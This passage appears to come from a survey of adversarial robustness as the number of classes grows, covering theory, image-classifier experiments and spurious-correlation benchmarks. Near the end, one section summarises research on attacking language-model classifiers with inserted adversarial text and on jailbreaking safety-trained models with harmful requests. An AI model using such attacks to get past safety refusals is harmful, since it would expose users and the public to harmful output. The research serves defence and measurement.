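These results apply when an adversary can choose the distribution of inputs, and they don't rule out efficient algorithms that use individual examples in some other way. At constant separation, the three-class theorem rules out only near-optimal error, so useful learning may still be possible. The results also depend on the noise matrix. Earlier methods invert it, which is impossible for the matrix above because its third row is the average of the other two. The matrix is easy to invert if each wrong label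 is equally likely and errors are not too common. The change at three classes is also specific to random noise, because the distribution-free problem is already hard with two classes when an adversary chooses the wrong labels.

Structure in the data can restore efficient learning. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) assumes that the data form clusters and the classes are separated by a large margin. Its algorithm finds the clusters, removes examples whose label disagrees with the majority in their cluster, and minimises a K-class hinge loss. It runs in polynomial time even if an adversary has entirely replaced some of the training examples. But the theorem allows the adversary to replace only a fraction 1/(4,096K²) of them. With ten classes, that is about one example in 410,000, so the guarantee would not cover CIFAR-10 if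 even one training image were replaced.

### The multi-class perceptron and the pairwise learner

Another way to add structure is to assume that the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma (2026) used this assumption to study the perceptron learning algorithm in *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals*. The K-class perceptron keeps one weight vector per class. Whenever it misclassifies an input, it adds the input to the correct class's weight vector and subtracts it from the predicted class's.

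Their hard example has no wrong labels. The class of an input is the position of its first positive coordinate, or K if none of the first K coordinates is positive. For example, (−0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.8) belongs to class 2. A linear classifier can approximate this rule by giving earlier coordinates much larger weights. With four classes, it could use the scores 1000x₁, 100x₂, 10x₃ and x₄. These are −300, 120, −5 and 0.8 for this input, so it correctly chooses class 2. If the first coordinate were 0.05, the correct class would be 1, but its score would be only 50 and the classifier would still choose class 2. Classifying more inputs correctly therefore requires larger ratios between successive weights.

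Placing every boundary within an angle ε of its correct position requires each weight vector to be about 1/ε times as long as the next. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, the longest is about 10^18 times as long as the shortest. Each perceptron update adds only one input of ordinary length, so reaching such weights takes a huge number of updates. Later classes matter less, because class i has a probability of about 2^(−i). Even so, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma prove that the perceptron can need K^Ω(log K) examples and updates to reach an error of 1/K, which grows faster than any fixed power of K.

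The example is hard for the perceptron because the algorithm uses one set of weights for all the comparisons, which leaves many inputs with tiny score gaps relative to the size of the weights. Linear programming can still find a linear classifier that fits clean labels in polynomial time, for any number of classes.

A pairwise (one-versus-one) learner avoids this because it gives each pair of classes its own linear boundary. In the hard example, the boundary between classes 2 and 5 depends only on whether x₂ is positive, so a weight vector of length 1 is enough. The correct class wins all its comparisons. The learner's output is improper because the pairwise boundaries need not come from any single set of K weight vectors.

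The learner also tolerates wrong labels, including ones that an adversary has chosen. Let opt be the lowest error that any K-class linear classifier can reach on the noisy data. The pairwise learner runs in polynomial time and has an error of at most

Õ(K^(3/2)·√opt) + ε,

where Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. It was the first such algorithm with an error bound that doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions. Proving the bound took new geometry, because the learner compares two classes using only the examples with those two labels, and these no longer follow a bell curve.

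For two classes, efficient algorithms achieve an error proportional to opt. The pairwise bound is much weaker, partly because one wrong label can affect every comparison that involves its class. Even ignoring hidden factors, the bound for ten classes is 32% when opt is 0.01%. When opt is 1%, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

These results support both the view that a third class changes the problem and the view that many classes reduce to two-class problems. The direct extension of a two-class algorithm can fail on clean data, while splitting the task into pairs of classes restores efficiency but weakens the error bound. For three classes, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma avoid the weaker bound by concentrating on inputs near the pairwise boundaries to refine them, which recovers an error proportional to opt. For more than three, this refinement works only if the best classifier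 has sufficiently regular geometry, with no two classes meeting along a boundary that other classes almost entirely cover.

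## Whether more classes make a classifier less robust

Networks trained on more classes usually do worse under attack, but this result is hard to interpret because several other things change along with the number of classes.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 50% on two equally common classes and 10% on ten. A robust accuracy of 60% is therefore poor for two classes, while the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 is well above chance. If we rescale accuracy so that chance scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, these results score 0.20 and 0.40. This correction is only partial, because an attacker can push an ordinarily trained network's accuracy far below chance, often to 0%.

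An attacker also has nine wrong classes to aim for in a ten-class problem, compared with one in a two-class problem. Suppose that for each wrong class, 5% of images are close enough to the boundary with that class for the attacker to reach it within the perturbation budget, independently of the other classes. The robust error is then 5% with one wrong class and 37% with nine, even though each boundary is as far away as before.

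The same effect appears without retraining. Deleting eight of the scores of a trained ten-class network can't lower its robust accuracy on images from the remaining two classes, because an attack then has only one wrong class to reach instead of nine. Some decline with more classes therefore comes from the measurement itself, and the interesting question is whether the network also learns worse boundaries.

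Ten classes are usually harder to tell apart than two even without an attack, which adds to the robust error. A two-class version of CIFAR-10 also has only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. When comparing two classes with ten, an experimenter can keep either the total number of images or the number per class the same, but not both.

Robustness also depends on which classes are added. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls a class vulnerable if its robustness is below the network's overall robustness, and a test that adds vulnerable classes will show a decline however many it adds. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) found that the DeepFool attack succeeds more easily on image datasets with finer class distinctions, where neighbouring classes are closer together. Adding "dog" to "cat" and "ship" changes how similar the classes are as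 well as how many there are.

Many errors in a ten-class test would not be errors if the classes were merged into broader groups. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD. When the network predicted the wrong class, that class was still in the right broad group, animal or vehicle, 76% of the time. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, the figure was 39%, compared with 5% for a group picked at random.

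This doesn't show that the network is robust at telling the groups apart, because PGD could succeed by producing any wrong class, including another class in the right group. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network chose the right group for 38% of images under ordinary PGD, but for only 25% when the attack targeted every class outside the right group in turn. Measuring robustness on merged classes therefore requires an attack that aims to change the merged answer.

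### Adding classes one at a time

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained networks on increasing numbers of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adding the classes in numerical order. To exclude errors made without an attack, they scored each network only on images it classified correctly before the attack. On all three datasets, the share of these images that the network still classified correctly under attack fell as the number of classes rose, though not smoothly.

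The training set grew with the number of classes, so part of the decline with more classes may come from the extra images. In another experiment in the same paper, Sun and colleagues kept the number of classes fixed and found that extra training images first lowered this survival rate and only later raised it, with the turning point coming latest on CIFAR-10. The order of the classes also matters. CIFAR-10 starts with planes and cars and continues with six kinds of animal, so going from two classes to eight adds animals that resemble one another to a set that had only vehicles.

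Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of training data by running the test twice on MNIST. They chose MNIST because a network can reach similar clean accuracy on two digits and on ten. They trained nine networks, from one for the digits 0 and 1 to one for all ten digits. In one version, each network had all the available images of its digits. In the other, every network had 10,000 images split evenly among its digits, so the number per digit fell from 5,000 with two digits to 1,000 with ten. Accuracy under attack fell with more digits in both versions, so neither a larger training set nor fewer images per class can be the whole explanation.

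The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and is much weaker than PGD. Li, Fan and colleagues chose a weak attack because a strong one might have erased the differences between the networks. Their results therefore show how quickly ordinarily trained networks start to fail, but not whether any of them would withstand a strong attack.

In both papers, the networks with more classes were less robust, but they also had more possible wrong answers and a lower chance accuracy. Those differences alone could account for much of the decline.

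### Keeping the question the same

Qian and colleagues removed most of these problems by using the same question for every network, such as whether a picture shows a cat. The first network trains with two labels, "cat" and "other". The next has three, "cat", "dog" and "other", where "other" now covers the remaining eight classes. Each further network gives one more class its own label, until the last has all ten.

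All the networks train on the same images and are tested only on telling cats from everything else. An attack succeeds only if it makes a network classify a cat as something else, or something else as a cat, so changing the answer from dog to horse doesn't count. Chance accuracy, the amount of data and the difficulty of the task are therefore the same for every network, and only the detail of the training labels varies.

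Qian and colleagues repeated this for 20 random orderings of the CIFAR-10 classes, because some classes are easier to attack than others. Each network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, adversarially trained with ten PGD steps and a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Networks with ten and six labels differed little, but those with four or two were clearly more robust. When Qian and colleagues trained the same series of networks without attacks, accuracy on clean images rose slightly with more labels. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also found that detailed labels help on clean images. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, training on all ten CIFAR-10 classes raised accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20%.

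Qian and colleagues point out that a two-label network trains directly on the question in the test, which might explain why extra label information helps on clean images but hurts under attack. This could matter more than usual in adversarial training, because every successful training attack on a two-label network crosses the boundary between cats and everything else. With ten labels, an attack on an image of a dog may push it towards "horse", and learning to resist that does little to protect the boundary between cats and the other classes.

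One of Ma and colleagues' experiments counts somewhat against this explanation. They trained a CIFAR-100 network on attacks aimed at random classes outside the correct group, so every attack tried to push an image across the boundary between groups. Against the strongest 20-step attack, the network chose the right group for 22.1% of images, compared with 24.6% for ordinary adversarial training. However, a random target is often very different from the image, so these training attacks may have been too weak.

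Part of the decline may also come from how the networks choose a label. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gets a probability of 40% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 25% for the other eight classes together. A ten-label network predicts "cat", which has the highest probability. A two-label network with the same 40% for "cat" predicts "other", which has 60%. With more labels, an attack can therefore turn other images into cats more easily, but has more difficulty turning cats into something else. Nine tenths of CIFAR-10 images show something other than the chosen class, so the net effect over the whole test set could well be lower robustness. Adding up the probabilities of the other nine classes before choosing a label would remove this difference.

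### ROBIN and its confounds

If two-label networks are more robust, a ten-class classifier built from them might be too. Qian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ROBIN, a one-versus-rest classifier made of ten adversarially trained networks, one for each class. Each network's training batches contain about as many images from its own class as from the other nine combined.

These are the CIFAR-10 results against a 20-step PGD attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 or a maximum-norm budget of 8/255:

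| Network | Norm | Clean accuracy, one ten-class network | Clean accuracy, ROBIN | Robust accuracy, one ten-class network | Robust accuracy, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Euclidean | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18 | maximum | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Euclidean | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 | maximum | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |
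| Small convolutional network | Euclidean | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Small convolutional network | maximum | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |

ROBIN also gained about two percentage points when both systems trained with TRADES.

Qian and colleagues attacked ROBIN in several ways. One attack targets each of the ten networks separately and succeeds if any attempt changes ROBIN's answer. The strongest attack combines the ten scores into a single output, as in an ordinary ten-class network, and targets that output. Against the ResNet-18 version with Euclidean perturbations, the separate attacks fooled ROBIN on 3,263 test images and the joint attack on 3,641. Both succeeded on 3,259 of the same images. The joint attack adds little because the ten networks' gradients point in largely unrelated directions, so a perturbation that lowers the "cat" score does little to raise the "dog" score.

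ROBIN uses ten networks where the baseline uses one, so its advantage may come from combining networks rather than from giving each one fewer classes. Qian and colleagues reply that size alone doesn't help, since a single ResNet-50 was no more robust than a ResNet-18. But one larger network isn't equivalent to ten separate ones, and a closer comparison would be ten ten-class networks with averaged scores. Qian and colleagues did train five ten-class networks to compare gradients, and found that the gradients were more closely aligned than those of ROBIN's networks. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't measure how robust the ten-class networks would be when combined.

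Another weakness is that ROBIN's advantage depends heavily on the attack. Qian and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the answer. For ResNet-18 in the maximum norm, it left the ten-class network with 51.1% accuracy and ROBIN with 63.8%. ROBIN's lead was therefore 12.7 points under this attack, but only 1.2 under PGD, the stronger of the two here. The lead might disappear under AutoAttack, today's standard, which is stronger than 20 steps of PGD.

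AutoAttack can run on ROBIN, which has ten scores, but not in full on a two-class network. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced it, defines one of its losses as

−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The division stops an attack from failing just because a network's scores are very large or very small. A two-class network has no third-highest score, so the loss is undefined for it. The version that targets a particular wrong class also uses the fourth-highest score. A fair comparison between two classes and ten therefore needs a different attack, or a modified loss for both.

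ROBIN's advantage also depends on the budget. When both systems were trained at a Euclidean budget of 1.0, ROBIN did worse when tested at 0.5 (76.5% against 77.9%), better at 1.0 (63.6% against 61.7%), and better by a wider margin at 2.0. The absolute figures are uncertain. For networks trained and tested at 0.5, an appendix gives 75.0% for the ten-class ResNet-18 and 77.2% for ROBIN. Both are well above the main results, although the difference between them is still about two points.

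Other ways of combining simple classifiers did not work. Qian and colleagues' one-versus-one system lost a lot of clean accuracy. They also built a two-stage hierarchy that first separated animals from objects and then picked the exact class. It was less robust than a single ten-class network, even when attacks targeted only one stage at a time. Splitting first between the first five CIFAR-10 classes and the last five made the hierarchy weaker still. These results suggest that reducing the number of classes per network is not enough to make the whole system robust.

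Ma and colleagues tried a larger hierarchy on CIFAR-100, with one network to choose among the 20 groups and 20 more to choose among the classes within them. They compared it with a single network trained on all 100 classes, scoring both on whether they chose the right group. Against their strongest attack, the hierarchy was right on 24.4% of images and the single network on 24.0%. With TRADES training, the figures were 28.9% and 28.8%. They ran this attack on 1,000 images, so the hierarchy got four more images right in the first comparison and one more in the second. Under ordinary PGD, the single network did much better than the hierarchy.

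This near tie is compatible with Qian and colleagues' finding that robustness hardly changed between six labels and ten. Most of the loss in robustness may come from the first few extra labels. But Ma and colleagues used smaller networks in the hierarchy than for the single classifier, which could have hidden a benefit of the hierarchy.

The evidence that more classes reduce robustness comes from experiments in 2019 and 2020 on small networks and small images. Qian and colleagues' ResNets had a robust accuracy of about 44% in the maximum norm, even against PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The best current networks keep more than 70% against AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, and it is unknown whether extra classes make them less robust too.

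### Where finer labels help

Other researchers have found the opposite effect in networks trained without attacks. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained one ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and another on the 20 groups that contain them. The 100-class network's scores were summed within each group, and PGD attacked these totals directly. The network trained on the detailed labels had a lower robust error at every attack budget tested. The paper suggests that coarse labels allow a boundary that is too simple. For example, a network that must tell trout from sharks has to learn more about each than one that can label both "fish".

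Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that this can happen. In their model, each image belongs to one of k clusters, and each of the two classes contains about half the clusters. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Each image is its cluster's centre plus bell-curve noise. The network has two layers, and gradient descent starts from very small weights.

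With only two labels, every hidden unit ends up with weights close to a multiple of the sum of the centres in one class. This makes the network easy to attack. The attacker subtracts a little of every centre in the correct class and adds a little of every centre in the other, and these changes add up in the score. Ignoring the noise, with k = 10 clusters, five per class, and d = 3,072 dimensions, the attack needs a Euclidean length of only √(d/k), or about 17.5.

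If each cluster has its own label instead, each hidden unit aligns with one centre. The attacker must then move the image halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of √(d/2), or about 39.2. The advantage of detailed labels grows with the square root of the number of clusters.

Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that classifies every cluster correctly with very low loss but is about as fragile as the two-label network. The benefit of detailed labels depends on gradient descent finding the robust solution, and they prove that it does in their model.

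They also trained ResNet-18 networks on real images. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell the first five classes from the last five. Networks trained with ten labels were more robust than those trained with two, under both Euclidean and maximum-norm PGD attacks.

These results seem to contradict those of Qian and colleagues, but the training methods differ:

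| Experiment | Training | Labels compared | Question in the test | More robust under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | adversarial | 2 to 10 | one CIFAR-10 class or another | fewer labels |
| Ma and colleagues | adversarial | 20 and 100 | CIFAR-100 group | nearly equal |
| *How benign is benign overfitting?* | ordinary | 20 and 100 | CIFAR-100 group | more labels |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | ordinary | 2 and 10 | first or last five CIFAR-10 classes | more labels |

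Detailed labels and adversarial training plausibly have some of the same benefits, because both discourage a network from relying on one fragile mixture of features. When Li, Pan and colleagues used adversarial training with two labels on their artificial data, the network also learned to separate the clusters, though less fully, and became almost as robust as one trained ordinarily with ten labels. If adversarial training already provides most of the benefit, extra labels add less, and their drawbacks may outweigh what they add.

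The experiments also differ in how they group classes and merge scores. Qian and colleagues compared one class with nine and used the highest score, while Li, Pan and colleagues compared five classes with five and added up the scores. Either difference could affect the outcome. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to use the same images and the same way of merging scores with both kinds of labels and both kinds of training.

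Detailed labels also help when images change without an attacker's involvement. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) tested networks that were pre-trained on one image collection and then trained on a new task. It measured how robust they were when the new task's images changed in character. Pre-training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the most robustness. Merging them into 232 broader classes reduced it only slightly, and merging them into five still gave much more robustness than no pre-training.

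More outputs need not hurt adversarial training, either. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each class a substitute, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The network may classify an attacked image of a cat as "cat" or "substitute cat", and both count as "cat". They found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled the network whichever training method they used, so they added the substitutes to free it from having to treat clean and attacked images alike. They report that adding substitutes to four common training methods raised both clean and robust accuracy.

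The substitute classes don't divide the images by content, so adding them doesn't test the effect of finer labels. Measuring the gain in robustness also requires a careful attack. The step that merges each class with its substitute is outside the network, so an attack that doesn't account for it may waste its budget moving an image from "cat" to "substitute cat", which still counts as "cat" after the merge.

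## Whether findings from two-class experiments repeat with more classes

A two-class finding can repeat with ten classes even if nobody has proved that it must. For instance, Schmidt and colleagues' two-class model correctly predicted where rounding the inputs would help on image datasets with ten classes. Other findings have repeated only in part, and some effects that appear with ten classes can't occur with two.

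### Flexible classifiers and deep networks

In 2015 it was unclear whether all classifiers are fragile or only neural networks. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a limit that applies to much simpler classifiers. They define robustness as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier with no added constant, they prove that

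robustness ≤ ½ · (distance between the two class averages) + 2M · (error rate),

where no input is longer than M. An accurate linear classifier can therefore be robust only if the average inputs of the two classes are far apart.

Fawzi and colleagues give an example with tiny square images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line, but it can classify every image correctly from the brightness. If the images have four pixels and the brightness shift is 0.05 per pixel, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length 0.71. They conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are not flexible enough for the task.

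They expected similar conclusions for many classes but left them to future work. The limit extends easily to linear classifiers with many classes. Suppose a ten-class linear classifier makes no errors on images of cats and dogs, which are equally common. The average distance from these images to a tie between "cat" and "dog" is at most half the distance between the average cat image and the average dog image. The other eight classes can only bring the nearest boundary closer.

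Another of their two-class theorems also changes little with more classes. It shows that a linear classifier tolerates much larger random noise than adversarial perturbations, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. With 2,500 dimensions, the noise can be at least 15 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation and still have only a 1% chance of changing the answer. With 1,000 classes, the noise could cross any of 999 boundaries instead of just one, but adding up the chances of crossing each lowers the guaranteed factor only to about 10.

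The claim about flexibility is harder to extend, because it already gave mixed results with two classes. Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines of increasing flexibility to tell the digit 4 from 5 in MNIST, and planes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled all images to length 1 and estimated these average distances to the boundary:

| Classifier | 4 or 5 | Plane or car |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.04 |
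| Quadratic | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Most flexible (narrow radial kernel) | 0.32 | 0.06 |

On the digits, the most flexible classifier was four times as robust as the least flexible one. On the photographs, robustness barely changed with flexibility, though the more flexible classifiers were more accurate.

The theory doesn't explain the poor result on photographs. For quadratic classifiers, the main term of the bound is 0.87 on planes and cars, while the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class is 0.39. Moving an image onto that neighbour changes the answer of any classifier that fits all its training images, so such a classifier can't have a robustness above 0.39 on them, and the quadratic bound adds no further limit.

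Fawzi and colleagues tested convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, using DeepFool to estimate the distances. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error of about 35%. Adding a second layer clearly increased robustness, but a third added little. Widening the layer in a one-layer network made almost no difference. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, networks with 16 and 19 layers were equally fragile, and a perturbation of about 0.3% of an image's length was enough to fool either.

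The prediction held for the first added layer but mostly failed after that. This is only weak evidence about the effect of the number of classes, because the experiment also replaced support vector machines with neural networks, which have no agreed measure of flexibility. Training the same three networks on only planes and cars would have separated the effects of the two changes.

### Features that several classes share

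Some effects can occur only with three or more classes. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and used them to explain robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

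To measure how much a network relies on shared features, Wei and colleagues look at its last layer, where each class's score is a weighted sum of features. For each class, they list the terms of this sum for attacked test images of that class and average the lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the averaged lists of every two classes. It is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no features in common. Class attribution similarity is the sum of all the positive similarities, with each pair counted twice, so its maximum for ten classes is 90.

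They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at pass 108. The table gives the similarity, with robust accuracy in brackets:

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust point | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
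| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At every budget, similarity and robust accuracy rose and later fell together. Wei and colleagues found the same fall in similarity on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under Euclidean attacks, and in a transformer, a different type of network.

Their explanation is that wheels help a network at first because they rule out cats, ships and most other classes. But wheels also raise the score of "car" on a picture of a truck. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by giving less weight to wheels and more to features that only trucks have. Softer training labels weaken this effect because they give some probability to similar classes. When Wei and colleagues trained with such labels from a second network, similarity fell much less by the end of training.

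This evidence is a correlation, and one result in the table contradicts a simple link between reliance on shared features and robust accuracy. At 8/255, the network relied less on shared features at the end of training than after ten passes, yet its robust accuracy was 5.6 points higher at the end. Other things it learned in between must have mattered more.

### Why the effect is invisible with two classes

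Wei and colleagues also built a simple model with three classes, A, B and C, and six features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes has one shared feature. A feature has an average value of μ and bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero elsewhere. The score of a class is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times the sum of its two shared features. The lead of A over B is therefore

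w₁ · (A's own feature − B's own feature) + w₂ · (feature shared by A and C − feature shared by B and C).

The feature that A and B share cancels out because it adds the same amount to both scores. The feature that A shares with C remains, and it helps tell A from B because B doesn't have it.

Without class C, the only shared feature cancels, so the weight w₂ has no effect on any answer. A two-class experiment therefore can't show whether training keeps or discards shared features. The similarity measure also fails if the two classes have opposite weights in the last layer and no feature is negative, because the similarity between them can't be positive and the measure is always zero.

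Wei and colleagues prove that adversarial training always keeps w₁ positive but sets w₂ to zero once the attacker's budget exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2. This threshold depends on having two rival classes, because their loss counts only the stronger one. For an input from class A, the loss therefore depends on the weaker of its two shared features, which is lower on average than either feature alone.

They also prove that shared features are useful. As w₂ rises from zero to w₁, the classifier becomes more likely to rank the correct class above any single rival class under attack, because it can combine two noisy signals instead of using one. But the attack succeeds if either of the two rivals ranks above the correct class, which changes the result.

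With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.36. At a budget of 0.2, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases robust accuracy from 88.5% to 92.1%. At a budget of 0.4, the same change raises the chance of beating one particular rival class from 65.5% to 71.4%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 65.5% to 57.4%. In this example, training discards the shared features at a budget where giving them equal weight would do harm. The model shows why shared features are more fragile than a class's own features, but it doesn't show that discarding them causes robust overfitting.

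A two-class experiment could still test the explanation. If robust accuracy also peaked and then fell in a network trained on only two classes, the loss of shared features could not be the cause in that case.

### Uneven robustness across classes

Robust accuracy can differ widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* measured these differences on six image collections. The gap between the most and least robust classes was about 6 percentage points on MNIST, but reached 40 to 50 points on several other collections and 80 in a sample of ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with 52.1% robust accuracy overall had 71.6% on cars and 25.3% on cats. Cars were the most robust class and cats the least for all four training methods and all five attacks tested.

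Adversarial training made these differences much larger than ordinary training did. On CIFAR-10, the variance between classes was 28 times as large, even though every class had the same number of training images. Two other groups independently found the imbalance at about the same time.

Two classes can also differ in robustness, but every misclassified example of one is then assigned to the other. With ten classes, some misclassifications are more common than others. Attacks mostly caused cats to be misclassified as dogs and dogs as cats, while few animals were misclassified as vehicles. The low robustness figure for cats therefore depends heavily on which other classes are in the dataset, and an experiment with only cats and ships could miss it.

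The same study tested this dependence on 200 test images of cats that an attack had made the network classify as dogs. After the researchers removed all dogs from the training data and retrained the network, 119 of the 200 images resisted the attack. The attacker could still make the network assign the other 81 to some other wrong class, so removing the nearest class fixed about 60% of the failures.

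Removing a class is rarely an option in practice, so they also tried lowering the weight on the robustness term in TRADES for dogs alone. Reducing it from 6 to 0.5 raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 33.6% but lowered it on dogs by slightly more, from 43.0% to 34.1%. This trade-off resembles moving the boundary in a two-class problem, except that someone first has to find out which of the nine other classes matters. Wei and colleagues later suggested using the relations between classes to choose the attack settings for each class in training.

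Backgrounds also affected robustness. Many of the most robust cat pictures had plain white backgrounds. Giving every cat in the test set a white background, without retraining the network, raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The researchers also gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds. Under attack, the network then confused digits that had the same background colour, whatever their shapes.

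### Two-label tests of language models

Researchers also use two-class tasks to study language models, where they make it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger models are more robust. All six of their classification tasks have two labels:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
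- which of two conversations is more helpful
- which of two conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer

The experiments used classifiers from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The attacks added short text to the input, chosen either at random or by a search for text that misleads the model. An attack's success rate is the share of correct answers that it turns into wrong ones.

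Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word length task, size made no difference. The trends for Qwen2.5 were weaker still.

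Adversarial training gave much more consistent results. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but used more computation overall. They were also more robust than smaller models when the misleading text appeared near the end of the input instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust when the text appeared at the beginning.

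Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a given model, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep the same success rate. This advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew, so the researchers suggest that defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the models they tested.

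The only open-ended test used StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests. The model writes a reply to each request, and an attack succeeds if the model refused the request before the attack but a second language model judges that it answers the request afterward. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones were consistently more robust on this test, which was not the case on the two-label tasks.

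This difference is probably weak evidence about how two labels compare with open-ended replies. Only the models that wrote replies had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think safety training explains the cleaner trend, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example. The smallest model also refused only about 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest, so the attack success rates cover different sets of requests.

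Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training only on the classifiers, so their most consistent results, including the comparison of compute, were not tested on open-ended tasks. They also did not test tasks with a moderate number of labels, such as sorting emails into ten folders, which would be the simplest way to see whether the number of classes matters.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The background experiments with cats and digits are examples of a wider problem: a network may rely on a feature that happens to appear with a class in the training data but has nothing to do with it. The network can then make errors even without an attacker, when the feature no longer appears with that class. The two best-known tests of such misleading features, Waterbirds and CelebA, both have two classes.

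For Waterbirds, researchers cut out photographs of birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the network's accuracies on the four groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone has blond hair. The misleading feature is gender, and the small group is blond men.

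One common remedy is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the network to lower its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

A method that scores well on one benchmark may score poorly on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, which has many classes. But results on Waterbirds and CelebA, which both have two classes, also agreed only mildly, so the number of classes can't be the whole reason for the disagreement.

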